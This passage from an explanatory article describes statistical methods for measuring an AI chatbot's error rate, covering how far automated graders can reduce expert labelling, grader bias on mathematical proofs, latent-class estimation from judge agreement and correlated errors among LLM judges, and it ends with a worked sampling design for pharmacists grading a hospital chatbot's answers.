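Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. The best λ here is about 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 2.1 points, so the 200 verdicts give the precision that nearly 300 would give without the grader.

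When the grader gives only pass or fail, the best-weighted estimate is practically the same as the Begg and Greenes correction for selective checking. It is also about as precise as the stratified sample of 24 flagged and 176 other answers, because both use the same information. If the grader's verdicts are available before the experts start, using them as the strata is simplest.

All of this assumes that the sampling plan doesn't depend on the experts' verdicts. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on evaluating AI this way makes that assumption, though newer versions can handle items chosen in response to earlier verdicts. Evaluators who decide partway through to sample more from a cluster of errors need one of those versions.

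### Why a grader can seldom do more than double the labels

How many expert labels a grader can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that adding a grader to n expert labels can make the estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels would alone, however many answers the grader reads. The proof covers every unbiased method that relies on random samples and pass/fail verdicts. In the pharmacists' example, ρ² is one third, so their 200 labels could give at most the precision of 300.

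The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. Such a grader can therefore at most double the value of the labels.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 2% of answers wrong and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 2% of answers. The most useful grader with that error rate catches every error and raises one false alarm for each. It flags 4% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. The 96% it passes are all correct, so experts learn nothing more by checking them. The remaining uncertainty is about which flagged answers are wrong, and it accounts for about half of the original variance. Halving the variance has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. If the grader's mistakes are instead split evenly between misses and false alarms, 200 labels with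 the grader are only as informative as about 260 without it. If they are all misses, the grader flags nothing and is useless.

A grader can agree with experts on most answers without reducing the number of expert labels needed. A grader that flags a random 2% of this model's answers will agree with the experts on 96% of all answers and even give the right error rate. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with which answers are actually wrong, so the estimate needs as many expert labels as before.

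The theorem allows a larger reduction in expert judgements when grading is easier than answering, for instance because the grader has a reference solution. If the grader makes r times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of 2/r. The pharmacists' grader errs on 10% of answers and the chatbot on 15%, so r is two thirds and the limit is three. The actual factor is lower, at 1.5, because the limit assumes the most useful pattern of mistakes.

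Dorner and colleagues also calculated how much expert labelling a grader could save on two older benchmarks, using models that are now old. With pass/fail verdicts, the grader multiplied the effective number of expert labels by less than two, and often much less, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Results would differ with today's models, but under the theorem a grader would still have to be right more than 99% of the time to more than double the effective number of labels for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

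Without correction, a weaker grader can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the grader marks two-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every model tested correctly answers all the questions that the grader does. The models then differ only on questions the grader got wrong, where it marks correct answers as errors, so the best model ranks last. Dorner and colleagues add that a grader's bias can vary widely between models. Evaluators therefore need expert labels for each new model and can't reuse a correction from an older one.

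### How far graders depart from experts on proofs

The largest test of graders on advanced proofs is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 late undergraduate or early graduate problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, each in the field they publish in. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven language models, all old by now, then graded the same proofs.

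The table covers the three graders for which the study gives enough detail. The last two columns follow from the published rates and the formula n/(1 − ρ²), except that DeepSeek-V3's rate of failing good proofs is the study's own:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Most that 200 expert labels could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 300 |
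| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 270 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 230 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because the bad proofs it accepted partly offset the good proofs it rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro was the better grader, but an evaluator who relied on it alone would still have accepted more than a third of the bad proofs. Stricter instructions hardly changed its scores.

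The bias also depended on the field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because the models penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts did not require. A correction that experts worked out in one field would make the scores in another less accurate.

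Graders do better when they have a correct proof to consult. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a reference solution for each of 1,000 graded attempts at Olympiad problems. Three cheap open-weight models matched the human pass/fail decision on 80% to 87% of the attempts. Passing a proof only when all three models passed it raised agreement to 88%. For comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90% in mathematics competitions that grade proofs simply as right or wrong.

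Failing every proof would have matched the human decision on 66% of Grayzel's attempts, so 88% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. Even so, the published rates imply that this rule could make 200 expert labels as informative as about 420. The gain is more than twofold because only a third of these proofs were good, so the model graders were right far more often than the provers.

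Automated graders can be harsher than human graders. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while a language model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily, and it sometimes marked down solutions for differing from the instructor's.

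A grader can also be accurate on average for one model and not for others. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, an automated grader passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and human experts passed 81%. GPT-5 was the only model for which the two rates nearly matched. An evaluator who had calibrated the grader only on GPT-5 would have wrongly concluded that it needed no correction.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

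Lehner's method, which infers a system's accuracy from how often the judges agree, needs no known answers. Neither does an older one that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed for medical records, where several observers describe the same patient and nobody knows the true response. It is a latent class model, meaning that it treats whether each answer is right or wrong as a hidden category and infers it from the pattern of verdicts. For pass/fail verdicts, the algorithm works like this:

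1. For each answer, take the share of judges who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it is wrong.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate the overall error rate p and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

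P(wrong) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

where A is the probability of the judges' verdicts if the answer is wrong and B is their probability if it is correct. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong and each of three judges catches 60% of wrong answers and passes 95% of correct ones. If one judge flags an answer and two pass it, A is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 and B is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045, so the answer has a 27% chance of being wrong. A majority vote would count it as correct. The algorithm counts it as 0.27 of an error, and the average of these probabilities over all answers is the estimated error rate.

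Multiplying the judges' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent, as capture-recapture also assumes. If they are, three judges are enough to estimate the error rate from their verdicts alone. The frequencies of the eight possible verdict patterns give seven independent equations for seven unknowns, namely the error rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) solves these equations exactly and shows that they have two solutions. In the example, a 15% error rate with these fairly good judges produces the same verdict frequencies as an 85% error rate with judges who are usually wrong. Evaluators have to rule out the second solution by assuming that the judges are not usually wrong.

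The method can work well when the classifiers are designed to make independent errors. Corrada-Emmanuel trained small neural networks on separate records and separate features, so that their errors were almost unrelated. The networks then sorted 20,000 census records by employment status. The rarer status applied to 10.0% of the records. A majority vote of three networks gave an estimate of 17.9%, and the algebraic method gave 8.9%.

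The method can fail when the experts all miss the same errors. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Half of these errors are obvious, and each of three pharmacists has a 90% chance of catching each one. The other 75 wrong answers rely on an outdated dosing rule that all three pharmacists learned as students, so none of them objects. The pharmacists never flag a correct answer. Their verdicts will look the same as those of judges who catch 90% of all errors in a set where 7.5% of answers are wrong, and the algorithm will estimate those figures. The true error rate is 15%, and each pharmacist catches only 45% of the errors. Adding more answers, or more pharmacists with the same training, would not reveal the problem.

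Certain impossible results from Corrada-Emmanuel's equations prove that the judges' errors were not independent, but dependent errors do not always produce such results. The equations would give no such result here, because the verdicts are what independent judges would produce.

Language models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

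effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's algorithm got 70.7% of the items right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on one of Kohli's other datasets.

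Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, so using models from different developers gave little protection against shared errors. A panel of six leading and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share.

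A few trusted answers can also make the statistical model more useful. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) fitted a relative of Dawid and Skene's model to 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled items, using several classifiers' probability scores instead of their pass/fail verdicts. On tasks such as predicting hospital admission and detecting toxic comments, they estimated the classifiers' accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. Their error was 5.6 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone, and about the same as they would get with 600 labels.

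That is far more than a doubling, but it doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose limit applies to unbiased estimates from a single grader. Shanmugam and colleagues gain precision by relying on a model of how the classifiers' scores behave, so their estimate can be biased if that model is wrong. The advantage fell to a factor of 1.6 with 100 labels. For an error rate that other people will rely on, a few hundred expert labels and an unbiased method seem safer. The statistical model is more useful for spotting unusual judges and finding answers that need another look.

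### A worked design for 300 expert hours

Suppose the hospital group wants to know the error rate of its chatbot's 10,000 answers and recruits 12 pharmacists for 25 hours each. Reading an answer and checking its sources takes 15 minutes. The organizers write down every rule below before grading starts.

The population is every answer, including refusals, that the chatbot gave last month to hospital staff who asked about medicines. The organizers count refusals separately. The unit is the whole answer, which is wrong if it contains a false statement or omission that could change which drug or dose a patient receives. Judges mark the faulty passage and rate its severity separately.

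The automated grader flags 1,200 of the 10,000 answers. The organizers randomly draw 96 flagged answers and 384 unflagged ones, then randomly assign eight flagged and 32 unflagged answers to each pharmacist. The pharmacists do not see the grader's verdicts.

A second pharmacist reads a random 144 of the 480 answers without seeing the first pharmacist's verdicts. The overlap makes it possible to compare their verdicts. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) points out that methods that compare experts do not work when every expert handles different cases. Having all 480 answers read twice would take another 84 hours.

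Each pharmacist also grades 20 answers whose status the organizers already know, mixed in with the others. The known set contains 48 wrong answers, preferably real chatbot mistakes that later came to light, and 96 correct ones. Three pharmacists grade each wrong answer, and one grades each correct answer. If pharmacists catch 75% of known errors independently, all three should miss fewer than one of the 48 on average. If all three miss six, the pharmacists tend to miss the same errors, which their agreement on answers of unknown status would not have shown.

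Another pharmacist, acting as adjudicator, spends half an hour on each answer that a judge flagged or could not decide, with the objection and the sources at hand. Adjudicators give the same review to every flagged answer known to be correct and to some of those known to be wrong, so that they can't tell which answers are tests. Answers that remain undecided stay in the denominator as a separate category.

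| Task | Answers read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and practice | | 12 |
| First reading of the sample | 480 | 120 |
| Second reading | 144 | 36 |
| Known answers | 240 | 60 |
| Adjudication | 132 | 66 |
| Reserve for skipped answers | 24 | 6 |

Suppose that after adjudication 62 of the 96 flagged answers are wrong and four are undecided, and that 19 of the other 384 are wrong and eight are undecided. Only errors that the first reader found count here, because the known answers measure how many errors a single reader catches. The weighted error rate is

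0.12 × 62/96 + 0.88 × 19/384 = 12.1%

The undecided answers, weighted the same way, make up another 2.3%, so the rate before allowing for missed errors is between 12.1% and 14.4%. The unweighted share of wrong answers is 81 out of 480, or 16.9%.

Suppose the pharmacists spotted a known error in 108 of 144 chances, or 75%, and no known correct answer was counted as wrong. If they did equally well on the real answers, the true error rate is 12.1%/0.75, or about 16%. This figure already includes any errors among the undecided answers, because an undecided verdict on a known error counts as a miss. The second readings provide a check, because the first readers should have found about three quarters of the errors that the second readers found. If they found far fewer, the known errors were probably easier to spot than the real ones.

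The 12.1% has a standard error of 1.1 points from the choice of answers. If the pharmacists differ in strictness as much as the HealthBench physicians did, the choice of judges contributes another 1.9 points, for a combined standard error of 2.2 points. After accounting for missed errors and uncertainty about the 75%, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 22%. This interval does not account for false alarms. The pharmacists failed none of the 96 answers known to be correct, but they could still be wrongly failing up to about 3% of correct answers.

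The hospital group should publish:

- the population, the dates and the written rule for what counts as wrong
- the number of answers in each group, and how many of them the pharmacists read, skipped, found wrong or left undecided
- the weighted error rate with its bounds, and the corrected rate with its interval
- how many known errors the pharmacists caught, by type, and how many all three readers missed
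- how many correct answers they wrongly flagged, before and after adjudication
- the counts of agreement and disagreement on the answers that two pharmacists read
- how often the automated grader and the pharmacists disagreed, in each direction
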